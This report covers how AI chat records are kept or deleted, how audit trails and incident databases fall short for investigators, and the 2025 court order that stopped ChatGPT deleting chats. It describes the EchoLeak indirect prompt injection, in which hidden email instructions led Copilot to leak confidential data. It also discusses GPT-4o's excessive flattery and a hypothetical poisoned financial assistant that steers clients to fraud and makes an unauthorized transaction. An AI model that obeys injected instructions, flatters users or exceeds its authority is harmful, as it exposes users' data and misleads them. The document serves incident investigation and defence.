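# Disappearing AI conversations and the records needed to investigate AI incidents

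## What records an AI conversation leaves and how they disappear

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude normally run on their providers' computers, so a conversation leaves records in several places. A record's retention period is how long the provider keeps it, which may be minutes, years, or until the user deletes it. Many services now offer a mode in which conversations disappear sooner than usual, and a few systems process conversations so that the company running the service cannot read them. People have good reasons to want this privacy, since they tell chatbots about their symptoms, debts and legal troubles. But when someone comes to harm after using a chatbot, investigators may have no way to find out what the model wrote if the record of the conversation is gone.

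### The path of a message

An AI conversation can leave copies at nearly every step of its processing. Suppose someone types a question about a medicine into a chatbot app on a phone. The app encrypts the message and sends it to the provider's servers, which decrypt it and assemble the model's full input: the new question, the earlier turns of the conversation, a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), and perhaps stored facts about the user or text from a web page. The model produces a reply. Safety classifiers, which are models that score text for signs of harm or misuse, may check the question, the reply or both. The servers send the reply to the phone.

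The nearest copy of a conversation is on the user's own device, where the provider has little control over it. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) set up a Windows computer as if it belonged to a suspect. They typed prompts a criminal might use (such as requests for help with phishing emails), deleted chats, and searched copies of the disk and working memory with common forensic tools. They recovered chat history and traces of use even after deletion. Investigators can't count on the same result, because the study used a single machine and data held only in working memory is lost when the power goes off.

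Chatbots used in a browser can also share data with other companies. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Wang and colleagues opened fresh accounts on 20 chatbots, entered the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the browser's traffic. Seventeen chatbots shared some information with at least one third party. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent the full text of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did. None of the three lists Microsoft or Clarity as a recipient in its privacy policy.

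The account history is the copy on the provider's servers that the user can see. Uploaded files may be stored elsewhere. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a file that was saved separately. Many services also create memory summaries, which are short notes about the user that the software feeds into later conversations. A note might record that the user has diabetes without keeping the words in which the user mentioned it.

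Users can't see some of the other records a chat generates. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, compared the published policies and interfaces of five large chatbot services in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). He relied on the providers' public statements and did not audit their systems. The records he lists include device identifiers, IP addresses, rough location, timestamps, and the flags and scores that safety systems produce. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations. In the longest cases, a chat that reviewers have read can remain for three years after the user deletes it, and a safety score can remain for seven.

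Businesses that build products on a model usually reach it through an API, an interface for software, and API use leaves its own records. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days by default. These logs can contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs. To avoid repeating computation, the servers may also store encrypted numerical data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours.

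Backups of a conversation can outlast the original by weeks. If the chatbot passes part of a request to another company's service, that company applies its own retention period to the data. Training data may also contain users' inputs. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that six leading US developers feed these inputs back into their models, and that only some let consumers opt out.

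Deleting a conversation therefore erases some copies sooner than others and leaves some in place. With ChatGPT, the copies that remain include any chat that OpenAI had already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account.

### Transcript, log and audit trail

A transcript is the text of the user's messages and the model's replies. If it is genuine and complete, it establishes what the model told the user, such as whether an answer about a medicine gave a dangerous dose. It is much less useful for explaining why the model gave that answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists inputs and intermediate steps that an ordinary user may never see, including the system prompt, the web pages the model read, the output of filters, and the model's written-out reasoning. If hidden instructions in a web page hijacked the model, the transcript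 may show only a strange reply. A user's copy of the transcript can also be unreliable, because anyone can crop or edit a screenshot.

A log is any record a system makes of its own operation. It may include the transcript, or it may hold only times, model versions, tool calls and safety flags. From a log without the transcript, an investigator could learn that an account sent a message at 23:14, that a particular version of the model answered, and that a classifier flagged the exchange for self-harm, but not whether the classifier was right. The operator controls an ordinary log, so its value as evidence depends on trust in the operator.

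An audit trail is a set of logs complete and trustworthy enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one that also covers decisions by people, such as who approved a new model version and on what conditions. The proposed trail uses a hash chain to make tampering visible. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different string. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters entry 40, an auditor who recomputes the chain will find that the entry no longer matches its recorded hash.

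Someone who controls the whole file could recompute every hash from entry 40 onward. Ojewale and colleagues therefore allow for cryptographic signatures and for anchoring the chain with an outside timestamping service. Even then, the chain protects only the events the software recorded, and checking it won't reveal that an event was never recorded.

An audit trail can omit the conversation itself. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues built, the part that monitors a running model records a hash of each request and response, with at most a short preview of the text. A user who had saved an exact copy could use the hashes to prove that it matched what the system processed, but an investigator who had only the hashes couldn't read the conversation.

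Such a trail shows the order of events, but Ojewale and colleagues are explicit that this does not establish what caused them. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. From the trail, the bank could learn which model version was live, which prompt templates it used and who had authorized them, but staff would still have to work out why the customer got that advice.

### Four designs, by what survives

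An ordinary saved chat leaves the most complete record. The provider keeps the full transcript until the user deletes it, and usually for a while after that. How long some providers keep chats also depends on the user's other choices. Christakis found one provider that keeps chats for 30 days by default but for five years if the user agrees to their use in training, although the user can delete them earlier.

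A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but the provider receives it in readable form and may keep a copy for a limited time (up to 30 days for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*). Private modes do reduce exposure to third parties. Jazlan and colleagues counted 178 pairings of a chatbot with a third party in normal sessions and 13 in private ones, and they found no leak of content or identity in the ten private modes they tested. However, they studied browser traffic, which does not show what the provider keeps. The user loses access to the conversation before the provider deletes its copy, which complicates an investigation. A family that learns of a harmful exchange in the second week after it took place cannot open the conversation, though the provider may still have all of it. By the sixth week, the provider may have deleted its copy too.

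Under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement mostly for business customers, the provider does not keep prompts or replies after processing them, though automated safety checks can still run on each request. There are exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review and report them. Some API features also store content regardless of the setting. Ezell and colleagues accept that a comprehensive investigation may be impossible under a ZDR agreement. However, the agreement limits only the provider's records, and the deployer, meaning the business that uses the model in its own work, may have kept a full log. For example, a hospital could store every conversation with a chatbot that runs under ZDR. Investigators therefore first need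 to find out whether a missing record was the provider's or the deployer's.

A conversation leaves the least behind when it is processed in an enclave that keeps nothing. An enclave is a sealed part of a server, designed so that the server's operator cannot read its contents. The text is readable on the user's device and inside the enclave, which erases it when the request is finished. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which Meta announced in May 2026, works this way. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) concludes that Meta keeps no internal record of what users discuss there, beyond the fact that someone made a request.

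Zero data retention (ZDR) and an enclave may both leave the provider with no record of a conversation, but for different reasons. Under ZDR, text passes through the provider's machines in readable form and the provider commits not to keep it, but a legal duty can override that commitment. An enclave prevents the operator from reading the text at all, so it would have no past conversations to hand over even if a court ordered it to.

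(A model running on the user's own computer avoids the provider altogether. Christakis notes that such models are typically smaller and less capable, and need equipment and skill that most consumers lack.)

### How an enclave keeps its operator out

The technical name for an enclave is a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that neither the server's operating system nor its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several virtual ones, has access to. An administrator with full control of both would see only encrypted data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how newer hardware extends this protection to the graphics processors that run large models and to the links between those processors.

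The user can't inspect the server directly, so the user's device checks its software through remote attestation. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a digest of the loaded software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The device checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value expected for the published software. It sends the message only if they match, over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. If an operator secretly swapped in a version that copied conversations, the measurement would differ and the device would not send the message.

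All this establishes which program is running, but not whether it behaves well. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that software inside an enclave can still send data over the network or write it to disk, so somebody has to read the code. Whether a conversation is kept also depends on the program, not the chip. Shiina and colleagues built a system whose enclave saves encrypted conversation histories, which shows that a conversation can be sealed without being deleted.

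Designers build these hardware environments to resist software attacks, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) stresses, and have given up some resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. Users therefore have to judge separately who might have physical access to the machine.

### Evidence and exposure

A transcript that shows a model giving dangerous advice about a medicine also shows that the user was ill, and perhaps that she was frightened or couldn't afford a doctor. Investigators need the exact wording to establish what the model advised, but the same wording can harm the user if the wrong person reads it.

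Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* reports the case of Ryan Schaefer, who wrote to ChatGPT about smashing cars on the night of the incident and asked whether anyone could know it was him. Police arrested him several days later based on those messages, and he pleaded guilty to felony property damage. His lawyer said people put down thoughts "that they don't believe anybody else is going to see." The same kind of record exists for a user who has done nothing wrong and is describing a miscarriage or a bankruptcy.

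The second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes four ways a conversation can leave the user's control. The provider may refer an alarming chat to the police on its own initiative. The state may demand a conversation with a subpoena, court order or warrant. A litigant may obtain it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties can demand relevant records, and this happens in divorces and employment disputes as well as in famous cases. Thieves may also steal it in a data breach. Christakis writes that a chatbot conversation is legally "an ordinary record", without the protection the same words would have if said to a doctor or lawyer. Its protection comes mostly from the provider's retention choices and the user's own habits.

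Early deletion narrows all four routes and makes it harder for an injured user to prove what the chatbot told her. Providers have their own stake in deletion. Christakis and Swire observe that the more rigorously a company monitors for signs of imminent harm, the more material it creates for a later plaintiff or prosecutor to argue that it knew of the danger. Keeping fewer records protects users' privacy and may also protect the company from liability.

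## What incident databases hold and what investigators need

The loss of a conversation would matter less if someone outside the company had already recorded what happened. Public databases of AI incidents exist partly to keep such records. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Two of the best-known databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both depend on public sources, chiefly news articles, so they can include only the parts of a conversation that a journalist, court or company has already published.

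### How an incident becomes an entry

Anyone may submit an article, court filing or other public document to the AIID, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to preserve the full text of each source and to write their own summary of the event, usually one paragraph of about 500 characters. The entry also gives a date and names the alleged developer and deployer, the people or groups harmed, and the systems involved. It has no field for the user's prompt or the model's reply, so it includes a transcript only if one of the attached sources printed it.

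By March 2026 the AIID held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), which takes the figures from a tracker at MIT. For a harmful chatbot reply to qualify as an incident, editors look for a consequence, such as a user relying on the reply, a psychological injury or a leak of private information. A chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous dose of medicine would normally qualify only if the user took the dose and somebody published an account of it. The editors record the allegation without ruling on whether it is true.

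The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. A third model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. The OECD reports that the monitor takes in about 1,000 AI-related events a day and identifies between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards. The OECD does not verify the articles independently. It is developing a form for open submissions and plans to add court rulings.

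The OECD's monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. This limit suits a car crash better than an AI conversation, whose text may become public only when a family sues months later.

Most harms never reach an incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Nobody knows the real pass rates, but if, for illustration, each filter let half the cases through, one harm in 64 would appear in the database. When a conversation disappears,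 the case fails at the third filter. It may already have failed at the second, because relatives who never see the chat have little reason to suspect that AI was involved.

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to use the AIID to count conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Their software found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Because of the composites, their estimate of the conversations behind the 2025 entries runs from 10,014 to 110,025, so the number of entries is almost useless as a guide to the number of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that measuring harms this private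 requires surveys and data from the providers.

### The missing conversation

A typical entry is the OECD's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases*. Its two-sentence summary reports that courts and investigators are using people's chats with ChatGPT and similar services, and that this has led to legal consequences and privacy violations. Labels list consumers as the affected group and the harms as damage to reputation and to fundamental rights. A machine-written paragraph adds that chatbot data contributed to arrests and convictions.

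Someone investigating any of those cases would need to know what the user typed and when, what ChatGPT replied, which version of the model produced the reply, and how the police or the opposing party obtained the text. The entry contains none of this and doesn't identify the cases, so a reader has to look for the details in the news coverage, which may not include them.

The harm in that entry came from the exposure of the chats, whereas in AIID incident 106 it came from the model's own words, when Luda, a Korean chatbot, made offensive remarks about minority groups. This entry does list a cause, "distributional bias", which means roughly that the training data was skewed. But Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller information could identify the cause more precisely, for example by showing whether the instructions given to human raters had biased the feedback used in training.

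The label comes from a classification scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, built it for cases where outsiders seldom know the exact cause and experts have to infer likely ones. A cause listed in the AIID is therefore often an educated guess, and many entries lack even that. Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill in the basic fields reliably, but that the optional classifications are inconsistent and underused. The causal labels in MIT's *incident overview*, which a language model assigns to AIID entries, are broader still. About half the incidents are tagged as intentional harm and only 2% happened before the system's release, but this wouldn't help a family understand why a chatbot wrote what it did.

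No one seems to have published how many entries in either database include a transcript or how many have an established root cause, so the available evidence is qualitative. Ezell and colleagues compared several ways of collecting incidents and judged that the public databases cannot support a root-cause analysis of a particular case because they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025) and concluded that some uncertainty about them is unavoidable.

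This weakens conclusions drawn from the databases as a whole. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts 499 publicly reported incidents by type of failure and attributes most of them to the way people used the system. That may be right, but it may also partly reflect what the public can see, since news coverage often describes what the user did, while the system prompt and the logs stay with the company. Companies rarely volunteer these records. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found a lack of incident reports from developers, organizations that adopt AI and government bodies.

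### Three kinds of cause and the records that test them

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues tried to specify what an investigator would need instead. Their framework is written for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or email account, though much of it also fits ordinary chatbots. It borrows from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes.

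System factors are features of the AI that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and filters). In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. A user could not have worked that out from even a complete transcript of one flattering conversation.

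Contextual factors are specific to one occasion. The user's request may be ambiguous, a tool may be broken or have more access than it needs, or a web page may contain false information or hidden commands.

Cognitive errors are the failures closest to the harm. They occur when the agent overlooks an input, misinterprets it, chooses a bad course of action or carries out a good one incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behavior, without assuming that a model thinks like a person.

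Different records help to identify different kinds of cause. The system prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation and list of changes between versions help to identify system factors. The user's prompts, any outside text that the model processed and information about the tools help to identify contextual factors. The tool information includes which version of each tool the agent used, what the tool could do, what state it was in and what errors it returned. The model's replies, actions and written-out reasoning can be relevant to all three kinds of cause.

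Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report name the exact model and system version, link to public documentation, describe the tools, and include either a redacted log or its non-sensitive parts. The provider and deployer would keep the complete record and show it to investigators on request, rather than include it in every report. This record would contain the inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and anonymized identifiers for the user and session. They suggest a default retention period that a company could extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or have access to a user's accounts.

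Under zero data retention, the provider would keep none of the text in this record. Documentation and change logs can survive because they describe the product, not a customer's conversation. Investigators could still ask whether a recent update was defective, but they could not examine what happened on the day unless the deployer kept its own log. As a partial remedy, Ezell and colleagues suggest that providers grant zero-retention agreements only to customers who meet strict criteria, which may make some kinds of incident, such as misuse, less common.

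### A leaked document, with and without logs

Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's mail and files. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an attacker's email could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. This kind of attack is called an indirect prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognized the difference and complied anyway.

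Suppose something similar happened at a real company. An employee asks an assistant to summarize her unread mail, and a few minutes later a confidential contract is on a stranger's server. Several explanations are possible, and they require different fixes. The following table applies Ezell and colleagues' categories to them. In the table, "metadata" means a log that holds no text.

| Possible cause | Full logs | Metadata only | No logs |
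|---|---|---|---|
| An email contained a hidden instruction | The instruction appears in the text the model processed | The assistant opened an email just before the data left, but its contents are unknown | Investigators can find the email only if it is still in the mailbox |
| The employee asked the assistant to send the file | Her prompt shows the request | Looks the same as an injection | Depends on her word |
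| A filter failed, perhaps after an update | The log shows what the filter checked and how it scored it | Shows that no flag was raised and which version was running | Change records may reveal an update, but not its effect |
| The assistant had more access than it needed | The log shows the tool call and the permissions used | Shows which tool sent the data | Current settings may help if nobody has changed them |
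| The model misread the instruction, or recognized it and followed it | The written reasoning may suggest which | No evidence | No evidence |

Metadata can show much about when the contract left and by what route. It is much less useful for establishing whether the employee or an attacker asked for the file, which is what she would care about most. Even full logs leave the last row uncertain, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

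Detailed logs are feasible. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, and finds that a single session file can record its reasoning, the messages it sent and received, and its tool use. The study treats the reasoning as a form of evidence with no counterpart in traditional software.

### Running the model again

When the logs are gone, an investigator might try giving the model the same task again. How much this can recover depends mainly on what is left of the original input.

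With the complete input and the same version of the system, investigators can rerun the task as an experiment. They could remove the suspicious email and see whether the leak stops, or repeat the task several hundred times to estimate how often it happens. The results show what the system tends to do but cannot prove what it did on the morning in question, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the same prompt can produce different answers.

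The randomness also makes rare behavior hard to rule out. If a model follows the hidden instruction in one run out of 50, an investigator who tries 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. A company could run such a test in good faith and wrongly conclude that its product was not responsible.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a replay may also depend on the model's settings, the state of its tools, the documents it can retrieve and how the provider routes requests between models, any of which may have changed. A provider may also update or retire a model without announcing it. They therefore call for model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. (This is not the remote attestation that enclaves use.) Without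 such a link, an outside investigator usually has to assume that the model under test is the one that caused the harm.

Re-running the model cannot recover a lost prompt. Investigators would have to guess what the user typed, and the input also includes the earlier turns. Nobody could reconstruct a conversation of thousands of messages from memory, and Mengesha and colleagues observe that conversations often reached that length in the widely reported suicides of people who had confided in chatbots.

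### Who can reach the evidence

Even when the evidence exists, the person who was harmed may not be able to get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by the investigator's access. White-box access includes the model's internal parameters and training data. Grey-box access covers deployment records, such as prompts, logs and tool calls, but not the model itself. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs.

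They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorized transaction. The model's provider, with white-box access, traces the behavior to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm, with grey-box access, can show from its own logs that its safety checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document in its files does not reproduce the behavior by itself. The regulator has only the outputs, and the provider has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. The regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harmful advice but can't determine whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model was given.

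Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate these findings as high, medium and low confidence, but the ratings are part of the invented story. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their procedure across a set of real investigations. They also caution that in large models, methods for tracing behavior back to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, so the provider's answer would not automatically be proof either.

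The imbalance gets worse with time because evidence disappears. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they vanish, starting with the memory of the chips that run the model. The context window, meaning the model's full input, is second and is usually lost as soon as the request is finished unless someone logs it. Server logs last longer, but only if the operator has switched them on, so legal duties to keep logs, such as those in the EU AI Act for high-risk systems, matter a great deal to investigators. The model's parameters and training data last longest, and they usually stay with the provider. A bereaved family with a phone and a few screenshots therefore begins with black-box access at best and depends on the company for the rest of the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for requesting it.

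### Keeping more, and what it exposes

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies log inputs, outputs, model versions, settings, and any changes to the system or its safeguards, in a form that makes tampering detectable. Its template for incident reports requires the model's name and version and a description of what the system did, and lets the reporter mark a date as known, estimated or unknown. The paper also reviews the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Many mention logging, but only about half describe a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Practice inside the companies may be better or worse than these documents suggest.

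AI services would still need to keep records for a while even with automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. People can report a problem only after they notice it, and the logs need to still exist when they do.

The same proposal asks companies to collect only the data strictly necessary for detecting and documenting incidents, and to avoid sensitive categories such as health data unless they are essential. Sidhu and colleagues accept that this can conflict with their demand for traceable records, and they list the balance between complete records and privacy as an open problem. For example, health data is essential in a case about dangerous medical advice, but a company cannot know in advance which of its millions of medical conversations will matter. Replacing names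 with codes gives only partial protection, because attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also conclude that access to evidence needs limits, because the most useful evidence may contain personal data or trade secrets. Researchers are exploring ways to analyze conversations inside an enclave, so that investigators receive the findings but not the text.

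Incident databases already record large-scale harm from kept conversations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* (2025) concerns the "share" features of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Qwen, Mistral and Grok, which let users create a web link to a conversation. Search engines and archiving services reportedly picked up more than 100,000 of these chats across 2024 and 2025, and people later scraped them. The chats allegedly contained passwords for software services (API keys and access tokens), personal identifiers and sensitive business information.

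The users had chosen to share these chats, but the OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* attributes part of the problem to users who did not realize that a shared link could make a chat public and searchable. OpenAI withdrew the feature after a public outcry.

Some copies of the chats remained after they were removed from search results. One of the five reports attached to the AIID entry describes OpenAI removing nearly 50,000 conversations from Google's index. Another describes more than 143,000 conversations from several chatbots that were still public on the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages. The archive had captured many of them by June 2024, about 13 months before the first news coverage.

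Even here, the database's summary leaves out detail. It treats six companies' services as a single incident, although according to one of the attached reports, Google never indexed the shared links of several providers. A user of one of those services who wanted to know whether her chat had been exposed would have to read the sources and then search for the conversation herself.

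## ChatGPT's temporary chats and the court order that stopped their deletion

OpenAI normally deletes its copy of a ChatGPT temporary chat within 30 days. From May to September 2025, however, a judge in a copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to keep most customers' chats, including temporary and deleted ones. In the same lawsuit, a group of news publishers later gained access to 20 million conversations, nearly all of them unrelated to the case.

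### What a temporary chat removes

As of October 2026, OpenAI keeps a temporary chat out of the user's history, does not use it to improve its models and does not create memories from it. A user who leaves the chat without saving it cannot reopen it. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days "for safety purposes".

Before the first message of a temporary chat, the user chooses whether it can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. Even with this personalization off, certain safety features may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. A user who copies the whole chat before closing it may therefore still lack part of the model's input.

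Some copies last longer than 30 days. If the user saves a temporary chat, it is kept like any regular chat. A custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular task) may send data from a temporary chat to an outside company, which can keep it for longer under its own policy. Eligible Enterprise customers can also retrieve their employees' temporary chats for 30 days through OpenAI's Compliance API, an interface for exporting a workspace's records, even though those chats don't appear in the employees' own histories.

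Regular chats follow a similar schedule once a user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a deleted chat leaves the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. A chat flagged by a safety classifier could fall under the security exception, and the post sets no limit on how long OpenAI may keep chats under either exception.

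In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's use of human reviewers. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI misled them about how private the chats were.

### A family that finds out on day 45

Suppose ChatGPT gives someone harmful advice on day 0, and the person's family learns of it on day 45. The table applies OpenAI's published retention periods to an ordinary consumer account, with no court order in force. It uses the October 2026 rule for temporary chats and the June 2025 rule for deleted chats.

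| What happened to the chat | What the family can open on day 45 | What OpenAI may still hold on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed in the history | All of it, if they can get into the account | All of it |
| It was temporary and the user never saved it | Nothing | Nothing, since the copy lasts until day 30 at most |
| It was temporary and the user saved it | All of it, as a regular chat | All of it |
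| The user deleted it on day 0 | Nothing | Nothing, unless a legal or security exception applies |
| The user deleted it on day 20 | Nothing | Possibly all of it, until day 50 at most |
| The user deleted it, but OpenAI had flagged it | Nothing | Possibly all of it, under the security exception |

For a regular chat, the date of deletion matters more than the date of the conversation. If the user deleted the chat on day 20, the family has at most five days to persuade OpenAI or a court to save it. They may not know they have any time, because the chat disappeared from the account on day 20.

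A saved chat is the best evidence, but anyone who can sign in to the account can delete the chat, or delete the account and every chat in it. A family that closes a dead relative's ChatGPT account, along with the phone contract and email address, starts the 30-day deletion period for every conversation in the account.

The family cannot see whether OpenAI flagged the chat and would have to ask the company. An anonymized copy may remain after the chat is deleted, but it won't help them if nobody can connect it to their relative.

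Another company's retention periods could differ by years. In Christakis's comparison of five large chatbot services, the longest retention periods after a user's deletion were three years for a chat that a human reviewer had read and seven years for a safety score. If only the score survived, the family could learn that a classifier had found something alarming, but not what the chatbot wrote.

### The preservation order of May 2025

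The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models. Other publishers, including the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis, later brought similar suits. Part of the dispute is about how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles, and the direct evidence is in users' conversations.

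In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting its output logs, the stored records of what users typed into ChatGPT and what it replied. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence in the case, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs. Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation* reports that she asked whether OpenAI could instead separate out the chats of users who wanted them deleted, or anonymize them. OpenAI had told the court that it could not preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work.

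Wang's *Order* of May 13, 2025 went much further, requiring the company to keep and separately store, until further notice, every output log that it would otherwise delete. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* explained that this covered consumers' deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI published the following rules and exemptions in June 2025.

| Customer | Normal deletion | Did the order apply? |
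|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Within 30 days for deleted or unsaved chats | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Administrators choose how long to keep chats; deleted ones go within 30 days | No |
| API | Inputs and outputs leave OpenAI's logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs the text | No |

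Wang confirmed the exemption for Enterprise at a hearing on May 27. OpenAI has told the court that it does not have possession, custody or control of those customers' logs. The order also did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. Individuals therefore lost the ability to have their chats deleted, while large organizations and businesses with a special contract kept it.

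OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad, forced it to break its privacy commitments to users, and was based on speculation that the publishers might find something useful. Chatbot records lack the legal protection given to conversations with a lawyer or doctor, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a similar "AI privilege".

District Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews Wang's decisions, rejected OpenAI's objections in June. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he noted that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for a legal process. The 30-day promise had always included that exception, though a person opening a temporary chat would have had little reason to think about it.

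### What remained after the order ended

OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, and the judge confirmed this in an order on October 9. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the order's two exceptions. Logs that OpenAI had already saved would remain accessible, and the company had to keep data from accounts flagged in the litigation.

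In an update that October, OpenAI wrote that it would keep storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. A small, audited legal and security team can access it only to meet legal obligations. The company said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The stored data starts in April, before the May 13 order, probably because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still inside their 30-day window when the order arrived.

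If the family in the timeline were asking about a harmful temporary chat their relative had in the US in June 2025, OpenAI might still have it today. The same chat in June 2026 would have been deleted by the end of July. The family would presumably need a court order to see the 2025 chat, since OpenAI holds it only for legal purposes.

However, they could not be sure that it exists. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions of July 9, 2026, alleges that OpenAI kept deleting chats while the order was in force. The publishers base this partly on a sample of 20 million conversations that they had selected for the case. They say OpenAI allowed over a million of these to disappear before delivering the sample, and replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, or more than two million, but these two figures add up to only about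 8.7% unless the first is well above a million.

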